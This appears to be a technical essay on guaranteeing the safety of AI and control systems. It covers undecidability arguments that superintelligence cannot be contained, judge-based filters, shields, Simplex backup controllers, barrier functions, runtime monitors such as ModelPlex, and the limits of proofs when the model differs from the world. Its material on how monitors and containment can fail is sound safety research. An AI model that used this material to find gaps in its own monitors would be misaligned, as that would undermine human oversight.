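"The program eventually closes every file it opens" is not a renewal property if there are at least two files. A program that always opens one file before closing the other can comply even though the files are never all closed at once. "Every request is eventually delivered" has the same problem in the corridor, where a new request can arrive during every trip. Termination is not a renewal property either, but in its case every finite beginning of an endless run is acceptable, so there is never a reason for the monitor to hold anything back.

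The monitor must also be able to undo or delay what it suppresses. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. It also can't pretend to move a delivery robot. A later section covers the same difficulty in monitors for language models that use tools.

### From undecidability to AI

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the halting problem. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Several authors have concluded from such results that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

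Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known argument, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, that no procedure can decide whether any given program, run on any given input, harms humans. If one could, we could take any program that is cut off from the world and build a second program that runs it and then does something harmful. The second program would cause harm if and only if the first one halted, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. To apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly infers from Gödel's theorems and the halting problem that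 sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

The proof about harm is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must be right about every program. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reply that engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. They add that designers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, though its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

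Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs and dismissed them. They wrote that formal verification suits tasks such as train scheduling but is unusable for a machine that has to help with epidemics or climate change. Their theorem doesn't support this engineering judgement. A system that can run any program can still have guaranteed properties. The verified xv6 kernel described earlier runs whatever programs its users start, and its invariants hold throughout. A rewriter can keep every program out of the boot sector, including one that simulates all others.

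Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. The control strategy must stop the machine when it would cause harm and allow it to act otherwise. The theorem therefore does not rule out a strategy that stops every harmful action but also stops some harmless ones. They accept that approximate methods exist but expect them always to have some error rate. A designer can build the check so that its only errors are refusals of harmless programs.

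Even very simple machines show how hard it can be to prove whether a program will halt. At one point, there were about 40 machines with only five internal states that people believed would never halt, but no one had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine with a proof checked by a proof assistant. Undecidability means that no single method works for machines of every size, so larger machines keep requiring new ideas.

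A more serious obstacle, which would remain even if every program halted, is that a monitor can't check for "harm" the way it checks for a write to cell 0. Nobody has a list of harmful actions for it to use, and some harm shows only after the action that caused it, as with the released resource.

### Building from parts that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always meet the intended standard. They propose that designers start from components already proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Designers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems this way.

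Their simplest construction is a filter. A judge function takes the model's input and output and approves or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a standard answer that the judge is known to approve. Every answer the system returns therefore passes the judge, whatever the model computed, but a system that often falls back on the standard answer may be of little use.

The model has to halt before the judge can assess its output. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. A language model halts if its developers limit the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model in a loop may not halt, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. Approving each of the agent's outputs separately does not establish that the whole sequence is acceptable.

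Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This requires a limit on the input as well. A program could take a number n, run another program for n steps, and do something harmful if the other program has halted by then. It would always halt, but determining whether it causes harm for some n would mean solving the halting problem for the other program. If inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them, which is about 10²⁴ inputs for L = 80. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be intractable, and that the answer may be that the system is misaligned. They also leave open how to write a judge function that captures what people want.

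In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that verification remains a problem even when systems are limited to finite, halting machines. Checking one finite system is decidable, though it can be PSPACE-hard. Checking that a property holds in every finite configuration is undecidable, by Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be at once sound (accepting no bad system), complete (accepting every good one) and tractable.

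Like the theorem about harm, this result applies to a verifier that must handle every case. The battery proof for the corridor robot covered corridors of every length because the designer had one particular program and a suitable invariant. A designer who can't have all three qualities can also give up completeness.

### What a cautious check costs

A conservative check accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets the requirement. It never accepts a bad program, but it rejects some good ones. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of enforcing "eventually halts" by accepting only programs that halt within 100 steps. This check would reject a program that halts at step 101.

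If a policy is undecidable, every conservative check that always gives an answer must reject infinitely many good programs. If it rejected only finitely many, listing them as exceptions would give a check that decides the policy. Better tools can accept more good programs, but not all of them.

For the corridor, a simple check might require a program to test the battery gauge before every outward move. This would reject the shuttle because it never reads the gauge, even though it never goes flat. For the shuttle to pass, its designer would have to fit a gauge and add a test that makes no difference.

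Conservative monitors restrict what a program can do while it runs. A rule against sending messages after reading a file prevents a program from emailing the file's contents, but it also prevents an assistant from reading a calendar and then sending an invitation. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a policy also enforces any weaker one, and that the strictest policy forbids everything.

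Schneider and Hamlen et al. both discuss proof-carrying code, which is one way to admit more good programs. The programmer supplies a proof that the program satisfies the policy, and the recipient's computer checks it before running the program. Checking a proof is decidable even when the policy is not. The programmer still has to find the proof, but AI agents have made that much easier. The shuttle's designer could submit the shuttle with the invariant for its battery, and the checker would accept it without a gauge.

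## How can an offline proof cover decisions made online?

Some planners are too complicated for a designer to prove anything useful about them. The designer can still let such a planner choose an agent's actions by putting a small filter between the planner and the motors, and proving the filter correct instead. The proof needs a set S of states with these properties:

- The agent starts in S.
- No state in S violates the safety requirement.
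- For every state in S, the designer knows a fallback action whose possible results all lie in S.

At each step, the filter checks the planner's proposed action. If all its possible results lie in S, the agent carries it out. If not, or if the planner hasn't proposed an action in time, the agent takes the fallback action. The next state is in S either way, so S is an invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network or a search that sometimes returns bad actions.

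For the corridor robot, S can be the set of situations with b ≥ p + j, in which the robot has enough charge to get home in the worst case. The fallback is to head for the charger and wait there. The robot's reserve is b − (p + j). The earlier battery proof showed that a successful outward move lowers the reserve by 2 and nothing else lowers it, so the filter only has to refuse outward moves when the reserve is below 2. Unlike the shuttle, the robot now needs a battery gauge and has to count the blocks on each trip, but its planner can choose any move the filter allows.

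Engineers use several versions of this argument. They differ mainly in how they represent S and where the fallback comes from.

### A backup controller that takes over

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller performs the task and needs no guarantees. A high-assurance controller must keep the system stable and safe, even if it performs poorly. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches between the two controllers.

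The backup can have a simpler job than the main controller. A delivery drone's backup, for example, might only be able to land. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, because a controller with a simpler job is easier to verify. It also helps that the two controllers work differently. Running several copies of the same software protects against a broken computer, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that the copies share any design fault.

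Offline, the designer proves the backup correct and computes its recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Online, the decision module predicts whether the proposed action could take the system outside this region and, if so, switches to the backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to divide this work. The designer can reduce the online check to a precomputed formula for the next control period. Alternatively, the system can verify whole command sequences as it runs and use a stored safe sequence if verification takes too long.

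The proof assumes that the sensors report the true state, that the prediction covers everything that could happen before the next check, and that the switch happens in time. Suppose the corridor robot's decision module checked only every other step. Two outward moves lower the reserve by 4, so the module would have to require a reserve of at least 4. The robot starts with a reserve of 8, which falls to 6, 4 and 2 as it reaches cells 1, 2 and 3. If the passer-by blocked its first attempt, the module would check in cell 3, where the reserve is too low, and the backup would take the robot home without delivering its parcel.

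### Shields

A shield changes the main controller's actions only when they could lead out of S. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) proposed generating shields automatically from a specification. It argued that this was practical because a complex system tends to have few critical properties, which are relatively easy to specify.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Offline, the designer supplies the safety requirement and a coarse model of how the world can respond. An algorithm treats these as a game against the world and computes the states from which the agent can stay safe forever (see the earlier section). The shield allows an action if every possible result lies in this set. Online, it only has to look up which actions are allowed.

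One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, and the level has to stay below 100. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield doesn't need information about how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the learning agent learns.

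Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it forbids an action only if, in some world that fits the model, taking it would create a risk of violation that no later choices could remove. Both results depend on the model including everything the real world can do, but the model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.

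A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Replacing choices works with any learning algorithm, but then the shield has to stay on after training, because an agent whose mistakes were always corrected may never have learned to avoid them.

### A learning experiment

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested shields on a simulated mine pump. The pump must run after the water gets high and be off after methane appears, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Within these rules, the agent tries to maximise a separate reward.

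Each learning agent trained for 200,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds. The agents were then tested in a mine where high water and methane could occur together. Rewards were negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Training reward | Rules met in training | Rules met in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program built from the rules | −850 | 100% | 0% |
| Learner without a shield | −883 | 0% | 0% |
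| Same learner with a fixed shield | −807 | 100% | 0% |
| Same learner with a self-repairing shield | −807 | 100% | 100% |
| Learner trained with penalties for violations | −755 | 100% | 1% |

In training, the shielded learner followed the rules as reliably as the fixed program and earned a higher reward. The learner with penalties also followed the rules, and its average reward was higher still, though it varied a lot between seeds (standard error 54). A shield was therefore not necessary for compliance in this experiment, but it has the advantage that compliance follows from a proof, as long as the assumption holds.

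When the water was high and methane was present, the two rules required opposite actions, so the fixed shield had no safe action available. The self-repairing shield detected the broken assumption, changed the first rule to require pumping only when there was no methane, and computed a new shield. The 100% in the last column therefore refers to the changed rules.

### Plans that always leave another plan

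Model predictive control plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. A plan can be safe for all of those steps and still end somewhere with no safe way to continue. To prevent this, the designer requires every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states that the system can stay in forever.

Suppose the controller has found a safe plan of N actions that ends in the terminal set. It carries out the first. The other N − 1 actions still lead safely to the terminal set, and the controller can add one more action that keeps the system there. This gives a new safe plan of N actions, which the controller can use if the solver doesn't find a better one. A safe plan now therefore implies a safe plan at the next step, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility.

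The corridor robot's terminal set can be the charger. Without blocks, an eight-step plan would be four moves out and four moves home. After the first move, seven steps remain, and the robot can add "wait at the charger" as the eighth.

If the world can depart from the plan, the designer has to leave a margin. In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026) state the condition needed, which is that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it must still have one at the next, despite any prediction error up to a fixed size. Designers can ensure this by planning with tighter limits than the real ones. The corridor robot would plan as if its battery held only b − j units. A block lowers both b and j by 1, so b − j stays the same and the robot still has enough charge for the same plan.

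Here S is the set of states from which a safe plan exists. The designer never has to list these states, because the controller shows that a state belongs to S by finding a plan. Offline, the designer chooses the terminal set and the margins and proves that they are sufficient. The proof assumes that a first plan exists, and that the controller follows the rest of its old plan if the solver is late.

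### Barrier functions

For a system that moves continuously, the designer can describe S with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly in S. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If h starts at h₀, it is always at least h₀e^(−γt), which never becomes negative.

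Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must stay at least half a metre away. If d is its distance in metres, let h = d − 0.5 and γ = 1 per second. Since h falls at the robot's speed, the speed can be at most d − 0.5 metres per second. This limit is 2 metres per second when the robot is 2.5 metres from the wall, and 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. If the planner commands a steady 1 metre per second, the filter doesn't change the command until the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, and then slows the robot more and more as it gets closer.

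The designer has to find h offline and prove that the motors can always satisfy the inequality. The robot in this example can change its speed instantly, but one that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second, so its barrier function also has to include the speed. The filter solves a small optimisation problem online to find the permitted command closest to the planner's request.

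The proof requires the inequality to hold at every moment, but a computer updates its commands only at intervals. If the wall-avoiding robot updated its speed every two seconds, the filter could allow 2 metres per second at a distance of 2.5 metres, and the robot would hit the wall before the next update. Takayama and colleagues list this among the problems with such filters.

Barrier functions can also cover systems built in layers. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* that if each layer satisfies a generalised barrier condition and the layers are compatible, the whole system satisfies one too. This includes systems where a filter uses a simplified model of a machine to keep the full machine safe.

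### Three blocks instead of two

All these safety arguments would still hold if the planner only waited. A filter intervenes when an action would lead out of S, but a robot that never delivers its parcel violates its liveness requirement without taking any such action. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) noted that shields handled only safety, not liveness.

A designer can get closer to liveness by building S from states in which the goals are still achievable, as Georgescu and colleagues' shield does. The shield forbids any action after which the world could prevent the agent from ever reaching its goals, but it doesn't make the agent pursue them. With such a shield, the corridor robot could stand in cell 2 forever with a parcel on board, always able to deliver it but never doing so.

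A filter can also prevent progress. Suppose the designer learns that the passer-by can block the robot three times per trip instead of two. The reserve now starts at 10 − 3 = 7 and falls to 5, 3 and 1 as the robot reaches cells 1, 2 and 3. The last move to cell 4 would use 2, so the shield blocks it and turns the robot back. The reserve stays at 1 all the way home, so the robot can't turn round again before it reaches the charger. The same thing happens on every trip after it recharges, even if the passer-by never appears, so the robot stays safe but never delivers anything.

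Without the shield, the shuttle would deliver and get home on every trip with at most two blocks. But no program can guarantee both requirements here, because early blocks can leave too little charge for a round trip, as with the 9-unit battery.

A shield that enforced only the original battery requirement would let the robot reach cell 4 and deliver a parcel. But after three early blocks, it would have to hold the robot in cell 2 on the way home, like the monitor on the 9-unit robot.

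The simplest solution is an 11-unit battery. If that isn't possible, the designer can accept some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that computes the risk of each action offline, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield then allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold.

In the corridor, the risk is the chance that the robot never gets home. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being blocked, with at most three blocks per trip. If the robot reaches cell 3 without being blocked, trying for cell 4 carries a risk of about 1.4%. After one block, the risk is about 7%. A shield with a 5% threshold would therefore let the robot try for cell 4 only if it hadn't been blocked yet, and the robot would deliver on about 66% of trips.

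The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up. About 1% of trips would end with the robot stranded, so over 100 trips it would have about a 65% chance of getting stranded at least once. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, and they set the threshold at 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents learned quickly but still fell into the lava a few times. An agent without a shield eventually did reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

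### Shields that require progress

If the goal is achievable but the planner keeps delaying, a shield can steer it toward the goal. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for agents that choose their actions at random according to learned probabilities. Offline, an algorithm finds the actions the agent must never take, those it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps having the opportunity. Online, the shield counts how often the agent has passed up each group and raises the probability of that group's actions accordingly.

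Suppose the loaded corridor robot, with the original limit of two blocks, is in cell 2. Its learned policy gives waiting a weight of 0.98 and moving on a weight of 0.02. Each time the robot waits, the shield adds 0.1 to the weight for moving on. It then divides each weight by their total to get the probabilities for the next choice. After ten waits, the chance of moving on is 51%. The shield also rules out any action whose probability has fallen to a chosen minimum. If this is 5%, the robot is certain to attempt the move after 186 waits.

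A larger increment makes the agent act sooner but changes the learned behaviour more. Anand and colleagues suggest changing the increment during a run, for example to send a robot to its charging station sooner when its battery is low. They prove that the shielded agent achieves its goals from any state in which they are achievable. The three-block robot has no such state for repeated deliveries, so this shield can't help it.

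Some goals are also achievable only under a fairness assumption. Georgescu and colleagues added a rule to their mine that high water must always eventually clear. Their synthesis tool found that no controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay forever and keep the pump from ever running. They had to add the fairness assumption that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often.

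A goal with a deadline is a safety property, so an ordinary shield can enforce it. The logic used for safety requirements can express time limits. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of an agent that may not return to one place until it has visited another or until ten steps have passed.

With two possible blocks, the corridor robot needs at most 6 steps to deliver. If the deadline is 10 steps after the robot sets out, the shield can let it wait for 4 steps in total before forcing it to keep moving. The shield must track the time left, which makes the table larger. With three possible blocks, the algorithm would find that no deadline can be met on every trip, and the designer would learn this before the robot left the charger.

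### Safety below, liveness above

Takayama and colleagues assign the two requirements to different layers of the system. A planner, which works in discrete steps, is responsible for reaching the goal. It sends a target to a faster controller below it, which is responsible for safety.

The lower layer keeps the system safe whatever target the planner sends. It contains a reference governor, a program that moves the controller's target towards the planner's only as fast as is safe. If the system gets too close to a limit, the governor holds the controller's target still until the controller has caught up. The safety proof covers every possible planner, but it assumes that outside disturbances stay within a bound.

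Liveness needs both layers, so the designer writes a contract between them:

- The planner may change its target by no more than a fixed amount at each step.
- The lower layer must get close enough to each target before the planner's next step.
- The planner must reach the goal despite the remaining error.

The proof of the planner's part uses the objective value of its best plan as a ranking function. This value falls at each step while the system is far from the goal, although tracking errors can stop it from reaching its minimum. The proof therefore guarantees that the system eventually gets within a certain distance of the goal and stays there. If the planner can't find a plan, it repeats its last target. The system stays safe, but the liveness guarantee doesn't hold until the planner finds a plan again.

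Although the planner and the lower layer rely on each other, the proof isn't circular, because the planner chooses each target using only measurements it already has. The lower layer then follows that target, which produces the next measurement, and the proof proceeds one interval at a time.

For a similar reason, the governor changes the target rather than the motor commands. A barrier-function filter that overrides motor commands also changes how well the machine follows its targets, which the planner's model depends on. Changing only the target leaves the lower controller and its proof unchanged, so the designer can analyse the layers separately.

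Takayama and colleagues tested the design in simulation on an energy store that combines a battery with a supercapacitor, which can charge and discharge quickly. The supercapacitor absorbed sudden disturbances while the battery moved slowly towards its energy target, and the system met both requirements.

A contract for the three-block robot would fail at design time. The lower layer could guarantee reaching cell 3 and returning, but the planner would need it to reach cell 4.

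### Filters that block recovery

The argument at the start of this section assumes that the agent begins in S. If it ends up outside S, a strict filter can keep it outside. Suppose somebody moves the corridor robot to cell 3 with 4 units of charge and two blocks still possible. It needs 5 units to be sure of getting home. After a successful move to cell 2 it would have 3 units and need 4, so a filter that requires b ≥ p + j rejects the move. The robot stays in cell 3 forever, although it would get home unless the passer-by used both blocks. Pranger and Könighofer's shield avoids this by allowing the least risky actions when none is safe enough.

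*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a language model that controlled a simulated power grid. The grid started with overloaded lines and needed several actions to recover. Before each action took effect, a filter tried it on a copy of the simulator. If the filter rejected an action, the model could propose another, up to three per step.

A filter that accepted an action only if it left no line overloaded recovered the grid in 0 of 21 runs. Every route to recovery passed through states that were better but still unsafe, so the filter rejected the first step each time. With no filter, the model succeeded once. Filters based on the total overload recovered at most 9 of the 21. They could accept an action that changed the overloads on two lines from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, which lowers the total but nearly doubles the overload on one line.

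The filter that worked compared the lines one by one. It accepted an action if no new line became overloaded and no existing overload grew by more than about 5%. It recovered the grid in all 21 runs and in all 120 runs of a larger test. The strict filter again recovered the grid in none of the larger test's runs.

If the simulator is accurate, this filter guarantees that no new line ever becomes overloaded, whatever the model proposes. The guarantee is weaker for existing overloads, which can grow by 5% per step, or about 48% over the eight steps of a run. The filter does not guarantee recovery, since that depends on the model proposing useful actions. In a second test, on managing energy in buildings, one of the four models recovered in only 10 of 15 runs. In the scenario where that model failed, the filter accepted all its proposals, but the model never proposed the final action needed.

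## What does the proof say if the world differs from the model?

Poole and Mackworth's warning that a proof is only as good as its model applies to every guarantee described so far. In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, they note that designers can make proofs easier by simplifying an agent's surroundings, as factories do for their robots. On a public road, the designer of a self-driving car can simplify only the model, for example by treating everything as road, another car or something to avoid, and the proof is then about a world that contains only those three things.

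The corridor robot's battery proof assumes that the passer-by blocks it at most twice per trip. Suppose the passer-by uses both blocks before the robot leaves cell 0, and then blocks it a third time on the way home. In pairs of cell and battery level, the trip reads:

(0,10), (0,9), (0,8), (1,7), (2,6), (3,5), (4,4), (3,3), (3,2), (2,1), (1,0)

After two blocks, the robot has exactly one unit of charge left for each cell on the way home. A third block anywhere on that stretch leaves it stranded in cell 1 with an empty battery. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the robot never goes flat in a corridor with at most two blocks per trip.

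### Programs, models and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) made the general argument to a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. It began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when radar at an American early-warning station in Greenland picked up the rising moon and the station reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because tensions were fairly low, the system was new and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York.

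Smith thought that proving the software correct would probably not have prevented this. To prove a program correct, a designer writes a specification, which describes the desired behaviour, and a program, which gives the steps for producing it. Both use the terms of the same model, and nobody had put the moon in the model. The proof shows only that any system that follows the program meets the specification. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but in his view nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

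Simulation has the same weakness, because programmers build a simulator from the model too. Smith put more trust in experience with a system in the setting where people will use it, and regarded a proof as extra insurance. He still thought proofs were useful, because trying to write one forces designers to spell out their model and often turns up mistakes.

He also doubted that proofs could be extended to large programs, because in 1985 they covered at most several hundred lines. That doubt is out of date now that AI agents have helped to verify a whole operating-system kernel. His argument about models still holds. The kernel's proof covers power failures because Kaashoek and Zeldovich included them in their model, and it would not cover a hardware fault they had left out.

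A comment on *Modeling versus Implementation*, a forum post about theories of agents, suggests judging a safety argument by how close what the proof describes is to the code that runs, how much evidence supports the formal statements, and how well the model's assumptions can be justified or tested. The verified kernel does very well on closeness and evidence, but for a robot among people, the assumptions are usually the weak point.

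### Wrong dynamics, missing variables and wrong specifications

A model has the wrong dynamics if it includes the right quantities but misdescribes how they change. The third block is an example, because the model counts blocks but sets the limit too low. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed for the cross traffic. The lights were timed for faster vehicles.

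Other failures happen because the model leaves something out. The corridor model has no variable for whether the charger has power. If somebody unplugs it, the robot gets home from an unblocked trip with 2 units left, sets out again for the next request and goes flat in cell 2. The early-warning system had more than one such gap. When people recognised the problem with the moon and tried to override the system, they failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. A more careful designer might have thought of the moon but would have been very unlikely to foresee the iceberg.

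A specification can also fail to express what the designer meant, even if the model is accurate. Smith describes a program that has to split a number C into two factors, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and it has a valid proof of correctness. If the designer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

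The corridor robot's specification has a worse gap, because it doesn't forbid the robot from driving into the passer-by. The model would record a collision as a block that uses one unit of battery, so a robot that hits somebody twice on every trip would still meet both of its requirements.

Adding requirements helps, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that specifies its temperature, power use, cost and volume. The contract doesn't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. A good refrigerator may also violate the contract if a customer puts a toaster inside and complains about the temperature. People fill such gaps with common sense, which a proof checker does not have.

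Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, considers this the main problem in practice. In a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, engineers can prevent only some of these accidents by making their models of physics more accurate.

### Checking the model during the run

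An agent can detect some errors in its model by comparing what the model allows with what happens. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed a method for this in *ModelPlex*, along with a proof that it makes the right comparison. They designed it for systems that combine software with physical processes, such as cars and trains.

Their main example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank is draining. The level then changes at the rate f. The model allows the controller to choose any flow with

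−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

so the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. A theorem prover can show offline that the modelled tank never overflows.

At each step, ModelPlex checks whether the real tank's change from the previous measurement to the current one is possible in the model. Checking only whether the level is above m would detect the problem after the tank had overflowed. Checking the proof's invariant may also be too late, because once the invariant has failed, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the system safe.

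The prover derives this test offline from the model it has already proved safe:

1. The safety proof concerns all runs of the model. The prover now starts from a different claim, that at least one run leads from the earlier state to the later one.
2. It simplifies the claim. It replaces the endlessly repeated control loop with a single pass, solves the equation for the water level, and removes phrases such as "there is a time" and "for all times".
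3. Some of the remaining conditions hold for every possible measurement, and the prover discards them. The others become the runtime check.

For the tank, the result is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0,

where x is the earlier level, x⁺ is the new one, f⁺ is the chosen flow and t⁺ is the time since the last measurement. Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres, contains 95, and has at most 10 seconds between measurements. The controller may then add up to 0.5 litres a second. If it does so for 4 seconds, the level should be 97 litres. A reading of 98 fails the check, whether the cause is a faulty valve, a leak from another pipe or a bad sensor.

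Almost all the computation happens offline. Proving that such a formula holds for all numbers can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for one set of measurements takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes the check, every measured state is safe. The offline proof therefore applies to the real tank for as long as the checks succeed.

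If the model allowed no error, the checks would fail all the time, because real sensors, valves and clocks are never exact. The designer therefore builds tolerances into the model, such as a maximum sensor error, and proves the system safe within them. If the checks still fail often, the model needs revising.

A similar formula checks the controller's commands before they reach the valves. If a check fails, the system uses a fallback action from the verified model, as in the Simplex architecture. Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for models of cruise control, speed limits, the European train control system and a ground robot that avoids collisions. The robot's safety proof had 3,350 steps, compared with 38 for the tank. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the approach to the programs that run on the machine and tested it on commercially available robot hardware. Safety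 in their system depends only on the physical surroundings behaving as modelled, which the monitors check during the run.

### When the alarm comes too late

The corridor robot's battery proof tracked its distance from the charger (p), its battery level (b) and how many more times the passer-by can block it (j). A monitor that can read the battery and count blocks would accept a step only if these numbers change in a way the proof covers. A third block fails this check because j is already 0. The monitor then raises the alarm, and the robot falls back to heading for the charger.

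If the third block happens on the way out, the alarm comes early enough for the robot to get home. In cells 1, 2 and 3, it has 6, 5 and 4 units left after the block and needs 1, 2 and 3 to return. It abandons the delivery, recharges and can try again. If the third block happens on the way home, the alarm doesn't help. The robot needed every unit it had left, so the block leaves it one short, and the fallback is to go home, which it was already doing.

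To prevent this, the designer must allow for the deviation before it happens. Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor checks each proposed action against a version of the model in which the physical process can deviate by a limited amount. In the corridor, the designer could allow for one extra block per trip by requiring b ≥ p + j + 1 until that block happens. The robot could then never enter cell 4, because it would arrive with only p + j units. As in the previous section's three-block example, it would need an 11-unit battery to make deliveries.

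The new limit is also an assumption, and a fourth block would violate it. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system can be infinitely far from its model. They also need a limit on what can happen between measurements, when the monitor has no data.

A monitor can detect a missing variable only through its effects on variables that it measures. The unplugged charger is an easy case, because the battery level fails to rise to 10 when the robot gets home, and the robot can stay where it is. The moon would have been harder to detect, because its echoes would have fitted a model that attributed strong radar echoes to missiles. Collisions with the passer-by also fit the corridor model, so the monitor would accept them. It compares the world with the model and does not check whether the specification is what people want.

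### Putting a probability on the assumptions

If a designer can't be sure that an assumption always holds, data may show how often it does. The proof shows that the corridor robot gets stranded only if the passer-by blocks it at least three times. The chance of getting stranded is therefore no greater than the chance of a third block, which the designer can estimate from statistics about the corridor.

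Suppose an observer counts the blocks on each of 99 trips, and the fifth-highest count is 2. The observer predicts at most two blocks on the next trip. If all orderings of the 100 trips are equally likely, the next trip has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the top five, so predictions made by this method are right at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call the method conformal prediction and the condition exchangeability. The method doesn't require any particular distribution of blocks, but the next trip must resemble the earlier ones. That condition fails if a new company moves in next door, or if children discover that they can make the robot stop.

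A designer can instead put probabilities into the model. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being blocked, independently of the others and with no limit on the number of blocks. Under the shuttle program, the battery then goes flat on about 7% of trips, which is the chance of at least three blocks in ten attempts.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that blocks are independent. If the corridor is empty on half of the trips, and each attempt on the other half has a 20% chance of being blocked, the average is still 10%. But the robot goes flat on about 16% of trips, because the blocks come in clusters. A more cautious designer could assume only that the chance never exceeds 20%, whatever has happened before. The risk of going flat is then at most about 32% per trip, a guarantee that is easier to believe but less useful.

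Data are least helpful for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a designer needs about 300 independent trips without a failure. For a rate below one in a million, the designer needs about three million. Some systems cannot be tried safely. Smith's example was the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which he hoped would never have a real test.

### Guaranteed safe AI

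Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to apply this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. Their approach has three components:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

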